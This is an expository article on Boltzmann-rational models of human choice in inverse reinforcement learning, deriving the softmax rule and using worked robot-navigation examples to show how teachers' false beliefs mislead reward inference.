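# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice in reward learning, and why they fail when teachers hold false beliefs

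## How reward learning reads goals from human behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. Engineers usually give a machine its goal as a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each situation or action is, but for many tasks a complete one is very hard to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. It is easy to reward the car for matching the speed of the other cars, but the reward function must also score the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and balancing these numbers takes trial and error. In reward learning, a person, called the teacher, instead shows how to do the task, picks the better of two attempts, or pushes the machine back on course. A system called the learner then works out which reward function would explain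 that behaviour.

To infer what people want from their behaviour, the learner needs an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. This assumption is hard to get right because people do not reliably do what would get them what they want.

### States, actions and values

For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a small robot from the doorway of a room to a charging dock on the far side. A rug lies in between, and the trip takes three moves over it or five moves around it.

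Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. A *state* s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's position. An *action* a is something the teacher can make the robot do, such as "forward" or "left". The *dynamics*, T(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities that taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number for how good it is, to the teacher, to take action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n moves away by γⁿ. A *policy* π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

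The *Q-value* of an action ties these together. It is the total discounted reward to expect from taking the action now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

In the room example, reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, moving onto the rug gives −c, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The short route reaches the dock on the third move, so its Q-value at the doorway is 0.9² × 10 − c, or 8.1 − c. The long route reaches it on the fifth move, so its Q-value is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. The long route is therefore better only if the teacher's penalty for stepping on the rug, c, is above roughly 1.54.

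A change in the dynamics can change the best route even when the teacher's wants stay the same. If the robot's wheels catch on the rug three times in ten, and a caught robot stays there for good, the value of the short route drops to 0.7 × 8.1 − c, or 5.67 − c. Going round is then better even for a teacher who does not mind the rug at all. Q-values depend on both what someone wants and how the world works, so a choice alone cannot separate the two.

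### From a choice to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out early methods for a teacher whose behaviour is optimal. When a perfect teacher goes round the rug, the learner can infer only that c exceeds 1.54. Many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. Researchers call a reward *identifiable* when enough data would determine it uniquely, and a single route through a single room is far too little data to do that.

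Real teachers are imperfect, so most later methods deal in probabilities. The learner asks which reward function would have made the observed behaviour likely. Under *maximum likelihood*, it picks the reward parameters θ that give the recorded actions the highest probability. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write this as the search for the θ that maximises

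Σ log π̃(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where π̃ is the policy the learner assumes a teacher with reward θ would follow. The Bayesian version keeps a whole distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior belief P(R) and update it:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Boltzmann-rational models in reward learning assume that the teacher is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so the probability of the observed behaviour is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. Each action's probability rises exponentially with its Q-value.

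Suppose the learner in the room example considers only two possible rewards, one in which the rug is worthless and one in which it is precious, and starts out treating them as equally likely. Suppose also that a teacher would take the long way around 10% of the time if the rug were worthless and 80% of the time if it were precious. After one detour, the odds that the rug is precious are eight to one, so the learner assigns that reward a probability of 89%. A second detour raises the odds to 64 to one, or about 98%.

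*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this same inference to many kinds of human feedback, not only demonstrations. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to a path the robot might take. In the paper's example, a teacher compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids a rug. The learner can then discard every reward that favours the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration is more informative because the teacher could have steered the robot anywhere, including away from the goal. Pressing the off switch is also a choice, since the teacher could have done nothing. It amounts to preferring the path so far, followed by standing still, over whatever the robot was about to do. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner can combine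 them by multiplying their likelihoods. Comparisons have become the most familiar kind of feedback, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calls them the standard interface for aligning language models.

Copying what the teacher did works well enough while nothing changes, but a learned reward remains useful when something does. If the dock moves to another corner, the old sequence of joystick moves is useless, whereas a learner that has learned the reward for the dock and the penalty for the rug can plan a new route. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in how noisily the world responds to actions can spoil a copied policy without making the reward any less useful.

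A learned reward may not transfer well to a new environment. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, small errors in the reward cause large errors in behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations under one set of dynamics also determine only part of the reward. What they determine carries over only to dynamics that depend on much the same part of the reward. Watching the teacher under different dynamics can narrow down the reward further. For example, if the furniture is rearranged so that the detour takes seven moves, a perfect teacher who still goes round must put c above 2.79. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

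### The likelihood is a model of a person

The inference in the example depended heavily on the 10% and 80% figures. These came from the learner's *human model*, its assumption about how a reward function produces the teacher's behaviour, and not from observing the room. Every method of this kind has a human model. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the most common are perfect optimality and two versions of noisy optimality, and human behaviour is far more complicated than any of them.

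An error in the human model leads to an error in the inferred reward. Suppose the joystick is faulty and cannot steer the robot onto the rug, and the learner does not know this. The teacher will take the detour every time, whatever the rug is worth, so a detour carries no information and the learner's confidence should stay at 50%. The learner, still using its 10% and 80%, reaches 98% after two trips. After five, its odds are 32,768 to one. More data makes things worse because the error goes the same way each time. Statisticians call this a *systematic error*, and they call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters makes it correct. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans list mistakes about what a person can do among the ways a learner can go wrong, along with mistakes about what the person knows and plans in the long run. Jeon and colleagues, who advocate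 learning from all available behaviour, concede that a learner with a misspecified human model may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

Predicting a person's actions better does not automatically mean inferring their goals better. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, so 99% of the time they look like someone who enjoys boring tasks. Optimising a learner only to predict actions therefore does little to favour the true explanation.

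### Slips, false beliefs and planning biases

If a teacher minds the rug only a little (c = 1), the short route is better by the teacher's own preferences, at 7.1 against 6.56. The teacher might still go round the rug, for at least three quite different reasons.

The detour around the rug could be a *slip*, where the teacher meant to steer the robot straight but moved their thumb sideways. In that case, the teacher valued the two routes correctly and would have sent the robot over the rug on most other trips.

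Or the teacher could hold a *false belief* about what actions do. Someone who wrongly thinks that the wheels catch on the rug three times in ten values the short route at 4.67 and deliberately goes round on every trip. A teacher's *internal dynamics* are the dynamics the teacher believes in. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, describe a player who hits a tennis ball into the net and a driver who skids on an icy road. Such actions can be close to ideal if the world works as the person believes. They also cite a classic finding that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how projectiles move. People can also be wrong about the present state of the world. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed; a learner that assumes this person knew it was closed will infer that they like walks.

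The remaining possibility is a *planning bias*. The teacher knows exactly how the robot moves but looks only two moves ahead. Within those two moves, the teacher sees a penalty of 1 on the short route and none on the long route. The dock would decide between the routes, but it is too far ahead to be seen on either, so the teacher takes the long one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, found signs of limited foresight in two computer games. A model that let the planning depth vary with the situation predicted players' actions correctly 64.7% of the time in a road-crossing game, against 54.9% for a standard model with effectively unlimited foresight. In a driving game the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. These results are good evidence about how the players behaved but weaker evidence that the inferred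 reward improved, since the two models learned broadly consistent rewards.

Besides short-sightedness, another planning bias is having preferences that shift as a temptation comes close. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) concentrates on people with this bias, such as someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. In its main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the quickest road, passes a donut shop and goes in. She knew the streets but did not foresee that she would give in to temptation. Ignoring such biases can severely distort inference, as Steinhardt and Evans showed by simulating a procrastinator, also called Alice, who has nine days to finish a paper and leaves it to the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she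 finally wrote it, the estimate jumped back to roughly its starting point, because the learner could explain her behaviour only as heavy noise. A learner that also allowed for procrastination never became confident that she did not care.

Hong and colleagues locate false beliefs and short-sightedness in the equation for Q. A false belief puts the wrong T into it, and short-sightedness can enter as too small a γ. A slip changes neither T nor γ and affects only the step from values to action. On a single trip, all three errors produce the same path across the floor, and a learner that expects a faultless teacher will conclude that c is above 1.54.

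### The assumption of shared dynamics

To compute the Q-values behind its likelihood, the learner needs a model of the dynamics, and it almost always uses the real dynamics or its best estimate of them. This assumes that the teacher expects actions to have the effects they really have. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption and remark that it often goes unrecognised in methods that depend on it.

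The standard notation makes it easy to miss the assumption that the teacher knows how the robot moves. Ramachandran and Amir define IRL as learning a reward "given the dynamics of the system", so a single symbol, T, describes both how the robot moves and how the teacher thinks it moves. Arora and Doshi warn that the inferred reward is sensitive to errors in T, but they are concerned with whether the learner has modelled the teacher's surroundings accurately, including the noise in the motors. A single T cannot represent a teacher whose own model is wrong. The off-switch example makes the same assumption less visibly, since the learner treats the teacher as having compared standing still with what the robot was actually going to do.

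It is reasonable to assume that someone parking a familiar car knows how it will respond. The same assumption is harder to meet in the scheme of Villin and colleagues, where a laboratory might change the friction or the mass of the objects between demonstrations. Their main guarantees require the teacher to act optimally, up to a known level of noise, under whichever dynamics the learner has just selected, so an operator would have to know the new friction before touching the controls. An appendix relaxes this requirement, but adds an error proportional to how far the teacher falls short of optimal behaviour.

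## The Boltzmann choice rule and where it comes from

The Boltzmann-rational model gives every option a probability that rises exponentially with its value. In state s, the teacher takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in that state. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. The name comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann's formula relates the probability of a state to its energy and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax.

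Suppose the room with the rug has a third route, which goes round the other side and takes seven moves. A teacher who minds the rug a little (c = 1) values the three routes at 7.10, 6.56 and 5.31. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| β | Over the rug (7.10) | Around, five moves (6.56) | Around, seven moves (5.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
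| 5 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.01% |

At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher comes closer to always taking the best route. In between, the worse a route is, the less often the teacher takes it. At β = 5 the teacher takes the five-move detour about once in 16 trips and the seven-move detour about once in 8,000.

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists derived this formula from different starting points, and each derivation shows what kind of error the rule describes.

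### Luce's axiom

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce's derivation, published in 1959, starts from an assumption about how a person's choices from different menus are related. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues put it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021), the probability of choosing a from a large set A equals the probability of choosing something from a smaller set B within A, containing a, times the probability of choosing a when only B is on offer. Equivalently, the odds of choosing a over b do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

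The formula follows in a few steps. Assume that any option has some chance of beating any other. Pick one option r as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the odds of a against r when only those two are available. By the axiom, the odds of a against b in any set are v(a)/v(b). Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of a is v(a) divided by the sum of v over the whole set. Since v(a) is positive, it equals exp(α(a)) for some number α(a), which gives

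P(a) = exp(α(a)) / Σ exp(α(b))

In the room, when β = 1, the short route is 1.71 times as likely as the five-move detour. If a chair blocks the seven-move route, this ratio stays the same, and the probabilities become 63% for the short route and 37% for the five-move detour.

Luce's axiom establishes only that some number α(a) exists for each option. The Boltzmann rule needs the further assumption that α(a) equals β Q(s, a), and *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) introduces the link between desirability and reward as a separate step. A teacher who wrongly believes that the wheels catch on the rug could satisfy Luce's axiom, but their α would follow the value they expect from each route rather than the value they would get.

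### Noisy valuations

Economists usually start from a person who picks the option that seems best at the time, but whose impression of each option is noisy. The standard reference is Daniel McFadden's work of 1973. The teacher sees each action as worth

U(a) = Q(s, a) + ε(a)/β

and takes the action with the highest U. The errors ε(a) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

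To find the probability that a wins, multiply every U by β, which does not change the winner, and write u(a) for β Q(s, a). The density of a's noisy value at x is exp(u(a) − x) × exp(−exp(u(a) − x)). The probability that another option b falls below x is exp(−exp(u(b) − x)). Multiplying the density for a by these probabilities for all the other options gives

exp(u(a) − x) × exp(−S exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(u(b))

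and the sum includes a itself. Integrating over all x gives exp(u(a))/S, which is the Boltzmann rule.

Here β is the inverse of the noise level. The teacher draws new errors at every choice, and every option's error has the same distribution, so the noise cannot consistently favour one route across trips. Some versions allow a standing preference for particular options. In one that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, each option's error has its own average, α(a), so probabilities are proportional to exp(β Q(s, a) + α(a)). They also recount Matejka and McKay's 2015 interpretation, in which a person gives up some utility to learn what the options are worth, 1/β is the utility given up per unit of information, and α reflects what the person believed beforehand. This family of models can therefore represent beliefs, but the version commonly used for reward learning leaves α out.

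### Maximum entropy

The third derivation uses the principle of maximum entropy. *Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Under this principle, a modeller who knows little should choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, because any other would add an assumption that those facts do not support.

Jeon and colleagues apply this to a person who *satisfices*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. The only known fact is that the person's average result falls short of the best available by some amount ε. The modeller maximises entropy subject to that average and to the probabilities adding up to one. Attaching a multiplier β to the first condition and μ to the second, and setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero, gives

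−log p(a) − 1 + β Q(s, a) + μ = 0

Solving for p(a) gives a constant times exp(β Q(s, a)), where β is the Lagrange multiplier on the average-performance constraint. Each β corresponds to exactly one average loss ε. In the room example, β values of 0, 1 and 5 correspond to average losses of 0.77, 0.35 and 0.03. The modeller records how much the teacher loses through mistakes, but not which mistakes they make.

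Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same principle to learn the reward itself. They describe a path by its *features*, such as the number of moves on the rug and the number elsewhere, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these. They then look for the highest-entropy distribution over paths whose average feature counts match those in the demonstrations. Each feature needs its own multiplier, and the solution is

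P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

where f(path) lists the path's feature counts and θ lists the multipliers. These multipliers are the reward weights. The method has no separate β, because larger weights already make the choices more consistent.

Ziebart and his co-authors tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips not used to train it, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 77.3% for one that applied the Boltzmann rule to Q-values at each junction. Taxi drivers are a favourable case for a model that assumes the teacher's knowledge is correct, because they know the city and a turn into a street reliably leads to that street.

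The two Boltzmann versions in this test differ in what they treat as an option. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the options are whole paths, each has a probability of one third. If the options are actions, the teacher first chooses between two equally good actions, so the separate path has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each.

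### Choosing one step at a time

A distribution over paths is awkward when the world is partly random, because the teacher chooses actions but not their outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this by maximising the entropy of the actions alone. "Causal" means that each action may depend on earlier events but not on later ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

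Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the solution in full. They again attach multipliers to the feature-matching conditions and set derivatives to zero, and the result is a set of *soft Bellman equations*. With β written out (they set it to 1), these are

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

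π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. For a task with a fixed end, the learner starts at the last step, where Q is just the immediate reward. It computes V for every state at that step, uses those values to compute Q one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. The last line is the Boltzmann rule again, with V supplying the denominator.

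The only change from the ordinary Q-value is that a "soft" maximum replaces the maximum over later actions. The soft maximum is always a little higher than the value of the best option, because it includes a bonus for having several good ones. In the three-path example with β = 1 and no discounting, the shared stretch leads to a junction with two equally good continuations, so its soft value is higher by log 2, which doubles its weight at the start. The teacher therefore takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3, and each path has probability 1/3, as in the path version.

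Papers that call their models "Boltzmann-rational" compute later values in different ways. Some use the soft maximum, some use the ordinary maximum, and Chan and colleagues use the average over the teacher's own noisy choices. For the three routes in the room at β = 1, the soft maximum is 7.66, the ordinary maximum is 7.10 and the average is 6.75, so results from papers that use different methods are not strictly comparable.

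In all these versions, the dynamics enter through the sum over next states in the equation for Q. That sum represents what the teacher expects to happen after each action, so strictly speaking, T should be the teacher's internal dynamics. Reddy and colleagues note that earlier work used the true dynamics instead.

T also appears in the probability of a recorded path, which includes the probabilities of the transitions that happened. The real dynamics are correct for those transitions, which can hide the problem. But Gleave and Toyer show that these terms do not depend on the reward, so they drop out when the learner fits it. The T that remains, in the Q-values, describes the teacher's expectations.

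β and T are separate parts of the model. Chan and colleagues make use of this to build simulated people with different faults, each by changing one part of the equation for value. Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum. For the "illusion of control", where people overestimate their influence over chance events, they raise each transition probability to a power n and rescale. If the robot's wheels really catch three times in ten, a person with n = 2 plans as if they caught about 16% of the time. No change to β appears in that calculation.

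Mishandling randomness can also make a model attribute a false belief to a teacher who has none. When transitions are random, the 2008 method uses an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a choice between a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The approximation treats the lucky outcome as just another path, with a small fixed penalty of log 2. If the discount factor is low enough, the model predicts that the teacher will take the shortcut, as though they could choose which outcome occurs. The causal version avoids this error by averaging over both outcomes before comparing the actions.

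### Differences, scale and duplicates

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another gives

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)))

so only differences in value matter. Adding 100 to the value of every route changes nothing. A difference of 0.54 has the same effect whether the routes are worth about 7 or about 700.

The formula contains β and Q only as a product, so researchers cannot separate β from the scale of Q using choice data alone. A teacher with β = 5, a reward of 10 for the dock and a penalty of 1 for the rug behaves exactly like one with β = 1, a reward of 50 and a penalty of 5. Choices therefore cannot show whether a teacher is consistent because they choose carefully or because they care a great deal about the outcome. Researchers fix β or the size of the reward in advance, and a value of β from one study means little in another without the reward scale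 used with it.

Once β is fixed, noisy choices reveal the scale of the reward, unlike perfect ones. Gleave and Toyer point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes what a perfect teacher does. A noisy teacher's choices, however, become more consistent if the number is above one and less consistent if it is below one. Both kinds of choices still leave some ambiguity about the reward, because adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function φ of the state, leaves the teacher's policy unchanged.

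Because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Boltzmann rule makes implausible predictions when options resemble each other. In the textbook example, a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The rule keeps the odds between driving and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three options a third of the time. The commuter would presumably still drive half the time.

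Many paths through space are nearly identical. Bobu and colleagues tested how people choose among similar paths, using 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, and 47.5% chose the left one. The other group saw the same grid with two more paths of the same length on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of this group would go left, while the researchers' own model, LESS, predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. The choices of the 37 people in this group differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Neither prediction was exact, partly because people liked one of the three right-hand paths more than the others.

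LESS divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many other paths have similar features:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (density of similar paths)

Three near-copies then share roughly the weight of a single option. This changes what a learner infers as well as what it predicts. Under the Boltzmann rule, a demonstration with many close neighbours had a low probability anyway, so the learner infers too little from it, while it infers too much from a demonstration with few neighbours.

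LESS requires someone to decide which features make two paths similar. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and checked whether the inferred reward depended on which alternative paths the computer sampled. With one demonstration at a time and small samples, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann rule in two of the three tasks. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, it was less consistent. LESS also doesn't change the values assigned to paths, so it doesn't help when a teacher has misjudged where a path leads.

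The original rule also treats errors as unrelated over time. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who walks to work by a longer route four days running. If the learner already knows the person's reward, the rule still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day with high confidence, because past actions carry no information about the next one. If the reward is unknown, the learner can account for the repetition only by changing its estimate of what the person likes. Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies instead of paths, so it predicts that someone who has taken the longer route once is more likely to take it again. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players' actions far better than the original rule did.

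### From demonstrations to the off switch

Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to all the kinds of feedback that they treat as choices. They call the translation of an option into a path for the robot, or into a spread of possible paths, its *grounding*. The probability of a piece of feedback is then

P(c) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the paths that c stands for)

For four common kinds of feedback, the options and their groundings are as follows.

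| Feedback | The teacher's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the robot could take | That path |
| Comparison | Two paths on a screen | That path |
| Correction | Every push the teacher could give | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Stopping here, or the robot's planned path |

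With only two options, the rule makes the probability of choosing one an S-shaped function of the difference between their rewards. This is the usual way to turn comparisons of video clips into scores.

A single press of the off switch can be very informative. When the robot is at the doorway and about to cross the rug, stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 8.1 − c. With β = 1, a teacher for whom c is 1 would press the switch less than once in a thousand times, while a teacher for whom c is 12 would press it 98% of the time. A press is therefore nearly 1,200 times as likely from the second teacher as from the first.

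Both the options and the grounding can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who has to guess the teacher's options may guess badly. The grounding can be wrong too, because it supplies the consequences of the teacher's choice to the formula. In the table, each option stands for the path that would really follow, not the path the teacher had in mind. Jeon and colleagues treat punishment, however, as a preference for the path the teacher expected over the one the robot took, because studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations.

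### Why the rule became standard

The most obvious advantage of the Boltzmann rule is that it tolerates mistakes. A model of a perfect teacher assigns zero probability to every action except the best one, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward. If a teacher with c = 1 goes round the rug once, a learner that assumes perfection concludes that c is above 1.54 and can never recover the true value. The Boltzmann rule gives every available action some probability, which Gleave and Toyer consider important for modelling people, who often depart from the best course in complicated tasks.

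β also determines how much the learner concludes from each action. Suppose the learner is deciding between c = 1 and c = 3. One five-move detour favours c = 3 by about two to one if β is 1, and by almost 16 to one if β is 5.

Another advantage is that the rule is differentiable. Its probabilities change smoothly as the reward changes, so a computer can improve its estimate of the reward in small steps. For a single choice, the slope of the log-probability is β times the difference between the slope of the chosen action's Q-value and the average slope over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities. When the learner fits whole paths, the slope is the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and those that the current reward would produce. If the teacher steps on the rug less often than the model predicts, the learner raises the penalty for the rug. A perfect teacher's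 choices offer no such slope, since they stay the same as the reward changes until a different action becomes the best one.

The same calculation works when a neural network computes the reward, but the original argument from feature matching then no longer applies. Gleave and Toyer report that researchers have scaled methods in this family to learning from images, simulated robots and Atari games. When they wrote, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in fairly simple environments.

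Finally, the rule has just one parameter, β. A model can instead be trained directly on records of human behaviour, with no assumption about goals, but Laidlaw and Dragan point out that this takes a great deal of data from the setting in question, and the resulting model may not carry over to another. A Boltzmann model needs only a reward, the dynamics and β, so it can make predictions in a room where nobody has yet steered a robot. Having only one parameter also limits what the learner can correct. If a teacher keeps making the same mistake, lowering β brings the probabilities of the three routes closer together but never changes their order.

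## Why random noise cannot stand in for a false belief

A false belief about the world can make a teacher choose a worse option more often than a better one, which no amount of Boltzmann noise can do.

Suppose a teacher steers a delivery robot across a raised platform to a door. Reaching the door is worth 10 to her and each step costs 1, with no discounting. The path along the edge of the platform takes four steps, so it pays 6. A detour through the middle takes eight steps, so it pays 2. A low kerb makes it impossible for the robot to fall, but the teacher has not noticed the kerb. She believes that a robot on the edge path has a 10% chance of falling, and a fall would pay −100. She therefore values the edge path at

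0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−100) = −4.6

If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5, she takes the detour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (2 + 4.6))) ≈ 96%

The other 4% of trips are slips. If she knew about the kerb, she would take the edge path 88% of the time with the same β.

### Two learners, two wrong answers

The first case is a learner that already knows the rewards and only has to find the β that best explains the teacher's behaviour. It uses the real dynamics, so it values the edge path at 6 and the detour at 2. It then predicts a detour with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4β)), which is 50% when β is 0 and falls as β grows. No permitted β comes near her 96% detour rate. The best fit is β = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random, although this teacher is highly consistent. A β of about −0.83 would reproduce the 96%, but it would describe someone who prefers worse outcomes. On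 a platform with no edge, it would predict that she usually takes the longer of two paths.

A learner that has to infer the rewards can fit the teacher's choices perfectly. With β fixed at 0.5, this requires the detour to be worth 6.6 more than the edge path. If the learner can adjust how much she likes being near an edge, it lowers the value of the edge path from 6 to −4.6, which amounts to a dislike worth 10.6. If it can adjust only the reward per step, w, it sets w = +1.65 so that the four extra steps are worth 6.6. It then infers that she enjoys walking, although her true reward for each step is −1.

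The size of the mistake depends on how strongly she holds the belief:

| Chance of a fall she believes in | Her value for the edge path | Detours | Best β if the rewards are known | Invented dislike if β is fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 12% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2% | 3.88 | 28% | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 66% | 0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | −4.60 | 96% | 0 | 10.6 |

If she believes the chance is 2%, she still prefers the edge path, but less clearly, so adding noise to the model by lowering β reproduces her choices exactly. That lower β would be wrong on a platform without an edge, where she would again behave like someone with a β of 0.5. If she believes the chance is above 3.8%, she prefers the detour, and no amount of noise can reproduce that preference.

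### What the invented reward does in a new place

A wrong reward does little harm while the robot only repeats what the teacher did, but it causes problems when the robot plans for itself. Suppose the robot moves to a building where a walkway with a sturdy railing leads to the door in four steps, and the way round takes 12. The teacher can see the railing, so she would take the walkway, which she values at 6, compared with −2 for the way round. The robot subtracts 10.6 for being near an edge, so it values the walkway at −4.6 and goes round, losing 8 on every trip by the teacher's values.

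The same reward also penalizes danger too little. Under the learner's dynamics nobody falls, so the demonstrations contain no information about how bad a fall would be. The learner infers only a flat penalty for edges. On a platform that is dangerous, with a 50% chance of a fall, the edge path is worth −47 to the teacher. If the robot has no other estimate of how bad a fall is, it still values that path at −4.6, so it prefers the edge to a safe path of 20 steps, which is worth −10.

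The learner that inferred that the teacher likes walking does even worse. Each extra step adds 1.65 to its total reward, so it would never go to the door if it had no step limit. With a limit of 25 steps, it wanders and reaches the door on the last one, and that trip is worth −15 to the teacher.

The opposite false belief produces a worse result. Suppose the 10% risk is real but the teacher thinks the edge is safe, so she takes it 88% of the time. A learner that is given the true risk and can adjust only the reward for falling, F, must fit her choices by solving 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × F = 6. That gives F = 6, so the learner assigns falling off the platform the same reward as reaching the door.

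*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the same confusion in general terms. If a person has false beliefs about the dynamics and the learner assumes she knows the true ones, the learner infers a reward that "conflates goals and beliefs". The optimal policy under this reward is the one the person would think best, so a robot that follows it repeats her mistake.

### Noise preserves rank

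Under the Boltzmann rule, a teacher chooses the worse of two options at most half the time, and the worst of ten at most a tenth of the time. A teacher whose false beliefs reverse the order of two options chooses the worse one more than half the time, so the rule can't describe their choices unless the learner reverses the teacher's rewards too.

Skalse and Abate (2022) turned this into a theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and assumes its teacher is Boltzmann-rational, and ask which other kinds of teacher would still lead it to a reward with the right best policies. Their answer is any teacher who takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best action more often than any other. The errors need not follow an exponential curve, and they can be lopsided or different in every state. They think the requirement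 that the teacher sometimes take every action could probably be dropped, since most sensible algorithms would treat an action they never see as merely rare.

This favours the Boltzmann rule, because a learner that assumes a perfect teacher tolerates no departure, according to the same paper. But the theorem's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and the teacher on the platform fails it because her most frequent choice is not the best one.

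If the learner must rank all policies correctly, and not only identify the best ones, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result and adds that the error is harmless however the true β depends on what the teacher wants.

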